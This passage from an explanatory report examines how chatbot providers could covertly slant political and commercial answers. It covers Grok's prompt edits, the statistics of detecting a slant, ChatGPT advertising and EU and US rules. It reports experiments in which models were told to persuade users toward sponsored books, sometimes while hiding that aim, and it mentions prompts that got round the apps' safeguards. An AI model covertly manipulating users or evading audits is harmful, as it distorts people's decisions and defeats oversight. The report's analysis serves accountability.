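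The New York Times later measured the political effect of the prompts by giving the model the instructions xAI had used on different dates and asking it 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

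A broad instruction therefore changes a chatbot's behavior quickly but imprecisely. Telling Grok not to fear offending people also contributed to the July scandal. A narrower instruction, such as one to mention the rail line's shorter journeys first, would probably work more predictably, and fewer people would object to the result.

An edit to the prompt leaves a trace if the company publishes every version. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, turned Anthropic's published prompts into a dated history that lets anyone compare versions line by line. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported that xAI regularly released its prompts, while Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. In April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the prompts for its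 chat products. Either xAI had stopped updating its archive or Willison was applying a stricter standard.

xAI was criticised for updating its archive of published prompts by hand after Willison found that it lacked one of the lines the company blamed for the July episode. Readers of a published prompt have to trust that it is complete and that the company is using it.

### Memory and retrieved sources

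A provider could edit the instructions for using a chatbot's memories as quickly as the rest of its prompt, and the effect would differ for each user. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that half of the people in the study had discussed politics, elections or government with ChatGPT, according to the chatbot's own answers when asked about the participants. A provider that wanted to treat supporters and opponents of the railway differently would therefore have relevant information about many users. Outsiders could find evidence of this only in those users' private accounts.

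Retrieved sources are easier to inspect because chatbots usually cite them. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) describes a test in which Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked models from two companies to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%.

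GPT searched more often for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok concentrated on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, Reddit and news outlets.

Parikh then tested 30 races without web search. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that GPT still named 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to answer five times. Grok made no choice in 27 races and named Democrats in the other three. Grok's preference for Republicans therefore seems to come largely from its searches, while GPT's preference for Democrats seems to come from the model itself. The sample is small, but switching off one layer at a time is a good way to find the source of a slant.

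Adding a source may not shift a chatbot's answers in the direction the company expects. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked chatbots which party voters should support in a Japanese election, and tested Grok with ordinary web search alone and with web search plus posts on X. Adding X made Grok's recommendations lean further left, according to Stanford APARC, although the American debate would suggest the opposite.

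The mix of sources a chatbot cites can also change without any explanation to users. In the Princeton audit, 38% of ChatGPT's answers cited Ballotpedia before the 2026 midterms, and 10% did a week after the vote. Princeton CITP could not establish how OpenAI's system selects its citations.

### Models shaped by state rules

To follow the Chinese rules that Ball and Hackemann describe, providers could post-train the model or put filters around it. State censorship also shapes the training data. Unlike the edits to Grok's prompt, compliance has to be known to many people at every provider, and the rules are public. But a user who dislikes the slant gains little by switching to another Chinese provider, because the same rules apply there.

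A general quality test may not detect this kind of influence. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested how well chatbots answered questions about voting in the United States. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gave accurate, specific and complete information 63% of the time, close to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 (64%) and Meta's Muse Spark (61%) but well below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (89%). DeepSeek's mistakes often came from outdated information.

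China's government has no obvious interest in misstating an American registration deadline. A tester looking for state influence would have to ask about subjects that matter to that government, in Chinese as well as English.

### Why outside tests can miss a slant

Researchers often test a model through its developer interface, which lets other companies build it into their software, but the results can be misleading about the product ordinary people use. The New York Times also tested a business version of Grok, which ran without the instructions xAI gave the version on X. The Decoder says the business version's answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. A researcher who tested only that version would have missed the slant that people saw on X.

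In Convovo's test, by contrast, the models named candidates through the developer interface, but the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same direct question. An OpenAI spokesperson said the test therefore didn't reflect what people experience. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get round the apps' safeguards, and that the resulting recommendations largely matched his earlier findings.

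Even the developer interface can include hidden instructions. Every request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens, or fragments of words, that the researchers could not see or remove. That is about 900 English words by the usual rule of thumb.

Private conversations are harder still to check. Many of Grok's strangest answers were public posts on X, where anyone could read and copy them. *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it find problems quickly. ChatGPT conversations have no such audience. If a provider slanted answers only for residents of the city with the rail vote, researchers testing new accounts from elsewhere would not detect the slant.

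Testers also disagree about what counts as slant. An OpenAI spokesperson says in Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias. But the AI judges in the Princeton audit rated only 30% of ChatGPT's pre-election answers as roughly neutral. OpenAI's figure covers real use, most of which presumably has nothing to do with politics, while the Princeton audit used only political questions. A judge may also rate an accurate answer about the effects of tariffs as favouring one party. Researchers can measure the difference between two sets of answers more reliably than they can decide which set is neutral.

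### How many answers a test needs

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary in wording and slant. In CITP Blog's test of questions about local election news, two answers to the same question, with the same memory setting, differed by at least one point on the seven-point slant scale 24% of the time. A steady lean of 0.1 standard deviations is about 0.08 points on that scale, which is too small to detect from a single answer.

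Suppose researchers have answers from before and after a suspected change and want to know whether the average slant has moved. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80% power. If d is the size of the slant in SD, the number of independent answers needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the power. For a slant of 0.1 SD:

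n = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1,570

| Size of slant, SD | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |

If the rail resident compared ten answers from before the change with ten from after it, she could reliably detect only a slant of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. She would notice if her chatbot began praising Hitler, but not if it gave slightly more space to journey times.

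Researchers can use a smaller sample if they ask exactly the same questions in both groups. If 70% of the variation comes from the questions and 30% from chance, about 470 matched pairs are enough to detect a shift of 0.1 SD. This helps explain how the Princeton researchers could detect a shift of that size with 160 volunteers. Each volunteer could turn memory off, which gave the researchers a comparison. But no setting turns off a slant that a provider has built in, so outsiders would need answers saved before the change, or at least the old prompts and the same model.

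Researchers would also have to choose the right subject. Testing 100 subjects would take 314,000 answers, and about five would look slanted by chance even if none were. To keep the risk of any false alarm across all 100 subjects at about 5%, they would need about 3,700 answers in each group for every subject. Software can collect answers on that scale, and Miyazaki and Hall's main study used 36,300 queries. But that study used synthetic voters, and collecting as many answers from real people's accounts would be much harder.

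How quickly people caught Grok's failures is a poor guide to how long a subtle slant would last, since the known cases are the ones somebody noticed, often because the answers were outrageous. Some people did notice the milder rightward shift in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported their complaints on 8 July, soon after xAI had told Grok to treat some media information as biased. But the New York Times had to test many versions of Grok to show how far the answers had moved.

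### How many people depend on one provider

A Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), found that about half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Roughly a quarter use them every day. Political use seems concentrated on ChatGPT. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* reports that 70% to 85% of people who sent prompts about the two main parties or the midterms sent them to ChatGPT, with Gemini second. Evertune is a commercial data company, and its panel may not represent all users.

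If ChatGPT had the same share of all American chatbot users, it would reach about 35% to 43% of adults. In the earlier rail vote calculation, half of all voters used one chatbot, and quiet steering changed 505 votes. With these shares, it would change about 350 to 430. ChatGPT's lead means that one company could reach most people who ask a chatbot about politics. Some of them probably ask Gemini or Grok too, and the figures don't measure how many use only one chatbot.

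Users could protect themselves by leaving a slanted chatbot, but some may prefer one. Rozado warns that if chatbots differ in their politics, people may choose the ones that reinforce what they already believe. In 2026 Musk promoted Grok 4.20 by posting examples of it answering more bluntly than its rivals, and an xAI spokesperson called it "the only non-woke AI in existence". People who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release also liked it. Users are therefore most likely to leave over a slant they notice and dislike.

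Such sorting could increase polarisation, but it would also make it harder for one provider to convert the other side. If half of the rail line's opponents left after learning about the slant, the provider would change about 250 votes instead of 505. The provider therefore has a strong reason to keep a slant too small for users to notice.

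## When the chatbot also sells advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By 21 October it was offering them in 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. This separation seems important because, in an experiment on book shopping, sponsored books gained little from a good position on the screen but a great deal when the chatbot argued for them.

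### Beside the answer, inside it, or somewhere else

Suppose the resident asks a chatbot how to shorten her commute, and a car maker wants to reach her. The provider could:

- put a labelled advertisement for the car below an answer that the car maker had no part in;
- sell a place inside the answer, so that the chatbot recommends the car because its maker paid;
- use the conversation to choose advertisements that she sees later on another service, such as a social media feed.

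A labelled advertisement below a chatbot's answer works much like one in a feed, since the user can recognise it and scroll past. A sponsored recommendation within the answer would be harder to discount, because the chatbot writes the advice and the advertisement in the same voice. If the company uses the chats to target advertising elsewhere, the answer may be impartial, but what the user confided still helps advertisers reach them.

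New features are making these boundaries less clear. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, chatbots that businesses pay for and people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. They are labelled and separate from the user's original chat, according to CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads*. The business chooses the material its agent draws on, such as a product list. An OpenAI manager quoted in AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* expects these agents to be the future of advertising in AI products. CNA also reports that advertisers can let software adapt an advertisement's wording to the conversation above it. Such an advertisement could be reworded for a resident worried about cost, who had no use for a campaign's finished message about clean air.

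### What the companies allow

ChatGPT shows advertisements only to adults on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says people on the Free plan can turn them off if they accept fewer daily messages. The advertisements appear below responses with the advertiser's name and logo, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Since October, the company has also offered a picture format. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) illustrates this format with advertisements shown while ChatGPT generates an image.

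Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI chooses advertisements using an auction and a custom language model that infers what a person wants from several turns of conversation. Advertisers can describe the conversations in which their product would be relevant. They can also upload customers' email addresses and phone numbers to reach particular people, as they can on Facebook. If a user has left personalisation on, OpenAI may also draw on past chats and memory. OpenAI says advertisers never see any of this and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

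Neither rail campaign could currently advertise in ChatGPT, because OpenAI's *Ad policies* exclude political content. OpenAI also tells users that no advertisements will appear near conversations about politics or personal health. The company sets these rules itself and has already relaxed some. In April 2026 it stopped blocking advertisements by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal, although it still blocked them in sensitive conversations. The research company SE Ranking later found advertisements on 28.69% of the commercial healthcare questions it put to ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% for Google's AI Mode, which answers search queries with generated text.

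OpenAI says it separates advertisements from ChatGPT's answers technically as well as visually. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reports the company as saying that advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model. The one openly documented way for an advertisement to enter a conversation is for a user to ask ChatGPT about it. OpenAI says ChatGPT may refer to that exchange in later chats if the user has chat history switched on. Outsiders cannot confirm from the answers alone that this is the only way.

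Other providers sold advertising before OpenAI did. Schneier on Security notes that the AI search company Perplexity began experimenting with ads in 2024 and that Microsoft's Copilot followed a few months later. By January 2026, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus also carried ads. Google has the most experience selling advertising, which typically brings in 80% to 90% of its revenue.

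### Choosing a book with a salesman in the chat

Tang and colleagues made an early attempt to build a chatbot that advertises products. Their software identified the topic of each conversation and inferred the user's interests and personality from at most 30 minutes of chat. It then picked a product at random from ten simulated bidders, and the chatbot worked it into the reply. People called the hidden advertising manipulative once they learned of it. Even when the chatbot displayed an advertising notice, 49% of people did not spot any advertisements. Few clicked on the notice, and several asked the chatbot about the advertising instead. The researchers measured what people thought of the answers but did not test whether the advertising changed which products they chose.

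Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books shown and secretly marked them as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest.

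Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the Chinese models Qwen3 and DeepSeek v3.2. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

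| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

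Someone who chose at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, and the rate among people using the search engine did not differ reliably from that. The main finding, that the persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the search engine's rate, therefore compares the chatbot with a very weak form of advertising. Unlike real search advertisements, these were not matched to what people want. The comparison between the two chatbots without labels is more informative, because they used the same interface and differed in their instructions. Telling the model to persuade raised the rate at which people chose sponsored books by 34.4 percentage points.

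The researchers found no significant differences between the five models. All of them praised sponsored books more warmly and at greater length, but praise was not the best predictor of people's choices. Sponsored books did best when the model attached caveats to the other books or gave them only perfunctory descriptions. The models rarely made up claims. They used these tactics without being assigned them, so the pattern does not prove that the tactics caused people's choices. An answer that dwells on the rail line's shorter journeys and says little about its cost is slanted in the same way.

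Concealment made the chatbot less effective. When Salvi and colleagues told the models to hide their aim, the gain over neutral descriptions fell from 34.4 points to 13.8. Only 14.6% of participants in the concealed condition reported any bias.

### What a label does

The labels and warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but this could be due to chance. Based on the published standard errors, the plausible range is from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1. Labels might therefore remove a third of the chatbot's effect or none of it. The comparison is also slightly weakened by timing, because the researchers tested the unlabelled chatbot in January and the labelled one about two weeks later.

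The labels doubled the detection score, but only to 35%, even though the word "Sponsored" appeared beside the books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Someone may know that a publisher paid for a book to appear and still take the chatbot's praise for it as honest advice.

These results don't imply that the labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers work equally well. If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT won't argue for the advertised product, so it is closer to the neutral chatbot, with which sponsored books gained little. A Sponsored Agent is more like the labelled persuasive chatbot. But someone who has clicked on a car maker's advertisement knows that the agent represents the car maker, whereas the participants in the experiment used a chatbot that seemed to advise on the whole catalogue.

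### Profit and reputation

One reason to expect commercial steering is that nearly every provider needs money, while few owners want to sway an election badly enough to risk their business. Advertising also creates lasting pressure to do more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of advertising and AI "unsettling" (Schneier on Security). In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* that its advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Its goal for 2030 is $100 billion, according to AdExchanger.

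MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that some advertising agencies had complained days before the August announcement that their ChatGPT advertisements were not performing. A company that has to make its advertisements more effective will notice that the largest gain in the book experiment came from changing what the chatbot said.

The opposing argument is that a provider's reputation is worth more than any placement it could sell. OpenAI calls protecting people's trust its "North Star", and Schneier on Security, for all its criticism, accepts that companies selling premium subscriptions will need to build trust. Before any placement is sold, the calculation is roughly

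steering pays if: extra revenue > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose secret placements would earn a chatbot company $1 billion a year, and their discovery would cost it $10 billion in lost customers. The placements would be worth the financial risk only if the chance of discovery that year were below 10%.

The book experiment gives some evidence on how people react when they learn about hidden sponsorship. Before learning about it, participants could swap their book for $1. In each group, 30% to 39% kept the book, with no reliable differences between groups. After the researchers explained the experiment, the share keeping it fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, a drop that could be due to chance. If about 35% of the persuasion groups had kept the book at first, roughly one in seven of those people gave it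 up. That is a mild reaction, but it concerns one free book. A user who found that advertisers had been paying to influence the advice she got from her daily assistant might stop using it altogether.

OpenAI says its own measures of trust have not fallen since it introduced advertising. The company has an incentive to publish encouraging figures, and these figures measure how users respond to labelled advertisements, so they cannot show how users would respond to secret ones.

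The chance of exposure depends on who has to keep the secret. If a provider sold places in its answers to thousands of advertisers, each would know, and there would be contracts and invoices, so the reputation argument is strong. It is weaker where a provider favours its own products or its owner's political views, since no outsider needs to know. Complaints from users would not settle the matter either. Schneier on Security describes widespread speculation among ChatGPT users that they were seeing paid placements, so a true complaint might be lost among mistaken ones.

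Commercial motives are therefore more common than political ones, but they won't necessarily lead to more hidden steering. The best-documented case of a provider changing its chatbot's answers to contested questions is still Grok, and xAI did not make those edits to sell anything. Providers are more likely to loosen their published rules gradually, with each new ad format slightly closer to the answer than the last, than to sell recommendations secretly.

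### From buying to believing

Hidden persuasion had about 40% of the effect of open persuasion on book choices, but only about a tenth of the effect on political attitudes in Kalla's experiment. This is probably partly because a person choosing a free book wants a recommendation, has no position to defend and loses little by choosing badly, unlike someone who has opposed the rail line for years. Two thirds of the participants in the book experiment preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most of them can't have cared very much which one they picked. The rest of the difference may be due to exposure, because every shopper saw the sponsored books within minutes, while Kalla's participants encountered the hidden arguments only when the policy came up.

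The findings apply better to political choices that resemble shopping. A voter who asks a chatbot to compare five unfamiliar candidates for a transit board, with no party labels on the ballot, wants help choosing from a list, like a shopper. If the chatbot described one candidate warmly and added caveats to the other four, she might respond much as the readers did. Nobody has tested this, and she may take a vote more seriously than the choice of a free e-book.

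Selling advertising could also make a provider better at persuasion in general. A provider normally can't see what people do after a conversation, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) says advertisers can now report purchases back to the company, whose system can use them to improve results. No similar signal exists for votes. Lessons from sales also might not transfer to opinions. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the versions of a chatbot that changed the most opinions were not reliably the ones that won the most signatures.

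Most commercial steering would also not push users in one political direction, because rival companies would pay for opposite recommendations. It could still affect opinion where advertisers share an interest. Every car maker would like the resident to drive to work, and none would need to mention the vote. If she bought a second car after months of advice to drive, she would have less reason to want the railway.

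## Which rules and checks carry over to dialogue

Lawmakers wrote most of the existing safeguards for messages that somebody pays for or that a platform ranks, and a chatbot's answer is usually neither. A small, steady slant is a hard test for any of them. Suppose a provider tilts every answer about the rail line by 0.1 standard deviations (SD) in the line's favour. A slanted answer would then be more favourable than an ordinary one about 53% of the time, against 50% by chance. ChatGPT's memory shifted its answers by about as much before the 2026 midterms, but towards each user's own party rather than in the same direction for everyone. Nobody has measured how much such a small slant moves opinion, but a safeguard can still forbid, reveal or weaken it.

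### Labels and advertisement archives

A sponsor label shows who paid for a message. The European Union's AI Act has a different labelling rule for chatbots. From 2 August 2026, providers have to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. The resident already knows she is talking to an AI system, but she doesn't know that the provider favours the railway.

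The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, goes further. Political advertisements must carry a label, name their sponsor and disclose whether they were targeted. The regulation covers messages designed to influence a vote, including a local referendum, and can apply to an organisation that produces them in-house even if nobody pays. A provider that deliberately slanted its answers before a European rail vote might therefore be publishing unlabelled political advertising. But a regulator would have to find the slant and show that the provider designed it to affect the vote. The provider could also claim the exemption for opinions published under editorial responsibility, but it would then have to accept that responsibility, which chatbot companies have little wish to do. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in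 the EU.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep public archives of the advertisements they show. *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, began collecting views in November 2026 on how to make these archives more useful. OpenAI will have to publish one for ChatGPT. It would show who advertised cars to commuters, but nothing from the rail campaigns, because OpenAI doesn't accept political advertisements. It would also omit the slant, because that isn't a paid advertisement.

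The equivalent for a chatbot would be a dated public collection of its answers to a fixed list of questions. Outsiders could then compare this month's answers about the railway with last month's. But the list would have to include questions about the railway, and a provider that knew the list could give the listed questions special treatment.

### Data limits and an option without profiling

The DSA bars online platforms from using sensitive data, such as data about political opinions or health, to profile people for advertising. The EU's data protection authorities explain in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (EDPB, 2026) that this ban holds even where privacy law would allow the company to use the data. The ban applies to online platforms, but the Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is unclear whether the ban covers advertisements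 in ChatGPT.

Very large services that use recommender systems must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. The EDPB wants companies to present both options equally, without nudging people towards the profiled one, and to stop collecting data for profiling while the other is active. If the same applied to chatbots, providers would have to offer chat without memory as prominently as chat with it, and they could not keep building a user's profile while memory was off.

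Such a rule would protect the resident's privacy and stop a provider from treating supporters and opponents of the railway differently, but it would not prevent a slant that is the same for everybody. Personal profiles have added little to a chatbot's persuasiveness in most experiments, so limits on data would remove only a small part of a provider's influence over opinion.

### How far the Digital Services Act reaches

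The DSA's strictest duties are more promising because they apply to the service as a whole. ChatGPT became a Very Large Online Search Engine on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The category covers search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* describes ChatGPT as the first AI chatbot to receive the designation.

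OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. It must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including those to elections. It must also undergo an outside audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

These duties may not cover all of ChatGPT. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, according to Pinsent Masons. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions "including by searching the web", as quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many conversations involve no search. They think the chat function may still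 count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators or courts disagree, the law could cover a slant on the rail line when ChatGPT looks up the council's cost estimate, but not the same slant when ChatGPT answers from its training alone.

Grok's position is different because it is part of X, which already has these duties as a social network. Before the decision on ChatGPT, a Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been built into a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). The duties have achieved little so far. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok or assessed it as a possible risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is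 either part of X's service or a related system.

This is a weakness of any scheme in which a company assesses itself. A provider that had slanted its answers on purpose would be unlikely to list the slant among its risks. The yearly audit should correct for that, but auditors have left large gaps. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that many auditors declined to judge any area that regulators were already investigating, because they couldn't get all the relevant information. Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of the online shop Shein for this reason. Several companies also changed how they score risks, which makes their reports hard to compare from year to year. Above all, an auditor who checks whether OpenAI has a sensible process for election risks may never compare two sets of answers about a railway.

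### What researchers could ask for

Access to data could reveal the slant without the 3,000 or so test answers that an outsider would have to collect, because the provider already has people's real conversations. In the earlier example, 20,000 people in one city asked the same chatbot about the rail line. If half of them asked before the change and half afterwards, the typical chance difference between the two groups of answers would be

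√(1/10,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 0.014 SD

A slant of 0.1 SD would be seven times as large, so researchers with these records would almost certainly detect it, as long as people asked similar questions in both periods.

Vermeulen and Lemoine describe two forms of data access for researchers under the DSA. Approved researchers can request a company's internal data to study risks such as harm to elections. Other researchers, including those at nonprofit organisations, have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that investigates automated systems, is already using the access for approved researchers to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

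The second form is nearly useless for chatbots, because almost no conversations with them are public. The first would need strong protection for users, because people tell chatbots things they would never post. The provider could remove identifying details and release only the answers to questions about the railway, or researchers could run their measurements on the company's own machines. Even then, somebody would have to suspect the railway answers in particular before requesting them.

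Badouard (2026) writes in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* that French and European authorities are bringing in specialists in computing and data analysis to develop ways to audit chatbots. France will hold the first round of its presidential election on 18 April 2027, about three months after OpenAI's new duties begin.

### A record of changes before a vote

In November 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on elections for the largest platforms and search engines. Under the proposals, summarised in its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines*, companies should test their recommender systems for manipulation before every national election and record changes to them in the six months before the vote. Within 30 days of the election, they should report on how they reduced the risks.

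According to ABC Color's *Bruselas abre consulta sobre directrices contra 'deepfakes' e injerencia en elecciones* (2026), the draft guidelines recommend that chatbots and AI search tools cite reliable and official sources, warn users about possible errors, and not draw on organisations under EU sanctions. The guidelines would not be binding, but a company that ignored them would have to prove that its own measures worked equally well.

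Better sources would do little to reduce the slant, because the chatbot could cite the council's official forecast of journey times in its first paragraph and the official cost in its last and still satisfy the guidelines. The record of changes is a better idea because it could show when the provider edited a prompt or adjusted a reward, and investigators could then compare answers from before and after that date. But the proposal concerns recommender systems, and a provider might argue that its system prompt isn't part of one. The testing recommendation covers only national elections, so it would not apply to the rail vote.

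The Commission stresses that the draft is content-neutral and doesn't ask companies to delete lawful material or favour any viewpoint. A record of changes fits that principle because an official can check that it is complete without deciding which answer about the railway is correct.

### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulative systems outright, and this ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes. DLA Piper (2025) breaks the ban down into its elements. All of them have to be present:

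| What the ban requires | The slant on the rail line |
|---|---|
| Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable: every fact may be true, but the provider hides its aim |
| The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour | The provider has an objective of this kind, though the effect may be too small to measure |
| Appreciable impairment of someone's ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful: the answer still gives the cost, and other sources remain available |
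| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | True of a few voters at most, and nobody could identify them |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Hard to show, whichever way the vote goes |

The ban is broader than the one the Commission first proposed. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the final text covers harm to groups as well as individuals, and applies even when the distortion is unintended. A lawyer could therefore argue that swinging a referendum harms the whole electorate, even if no single voter lost much. That argument would be strongest for a large slant in a national election. A case over a 0.1 SD shift in opinion about a railway would probably fail on at least two elements of the ban.

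Without the requirement of significant harm, the ban might cover a good deal of ordinary marketing and public health work. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban include a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking among their examples of systems unlikely to cause such harm. So the same technique can be lawful or unlawful depending on what it leads people to do. Under the guidelines, advertising that uses AI to personalise its content also isn't manipulative in itself, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. But the harm requirement also means that a slant can escape the ban because it does very little to each person, however many people it reaches.

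The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes the rail case much better. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for their most capable models. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of human control. Its definition of harmful manipulation includes distorting the beliefs of large populations, particularly through repeated exchanges in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

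But the code lets the developer choose its own tests and decide how much risk to accept. It also focuses on what a model can do. Almost any current model could slightly favour a railway if its provider wanted it to, so a test of capability would not distinguish an honest provider from a dishonest one.

### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

The United States has tried to influence models through government purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. To meet the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the order's transparency requirement by disclosing documents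 such as the system prompt, the model's specifications or test results.

Taken literally, this would forbid a deliberate slant on the railway in any model an agency buys. It has no harm threshold, so it would apply at 0.1 SD as much as at 1 SD. But it covers only what the government buys, so a company could sell agencies a neutral version and keep the slant in its public chatbot. The business version of Grok already gave much more neutral answers than the one on X.

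The more serious objection is that the rule lets a government decide what counts as neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and has no comparable example from the political right. A vendor that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid answers that officials might dislike, and because most companies build their products on the same few models, that caution could spread to the public versions. Defenders of the order can reply that any large customer may set conditions, and that disclosure is a mild one. That reply is convincing for the disclosure requirement but less so for the neutrality test. A city government that wanted its railway built could use the same kind of clause to pressure a chatbot company by calling answers biased if they dwell on the cost.

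### What companies have promised

Two leading AI companies moved in opposite directions on persuasion in 2025. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it checks for before releasing a model. Its stated reason was that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The revised framework concentrates on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

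Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025 to track models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. This commitment too applies only to severe, large-scale harm.

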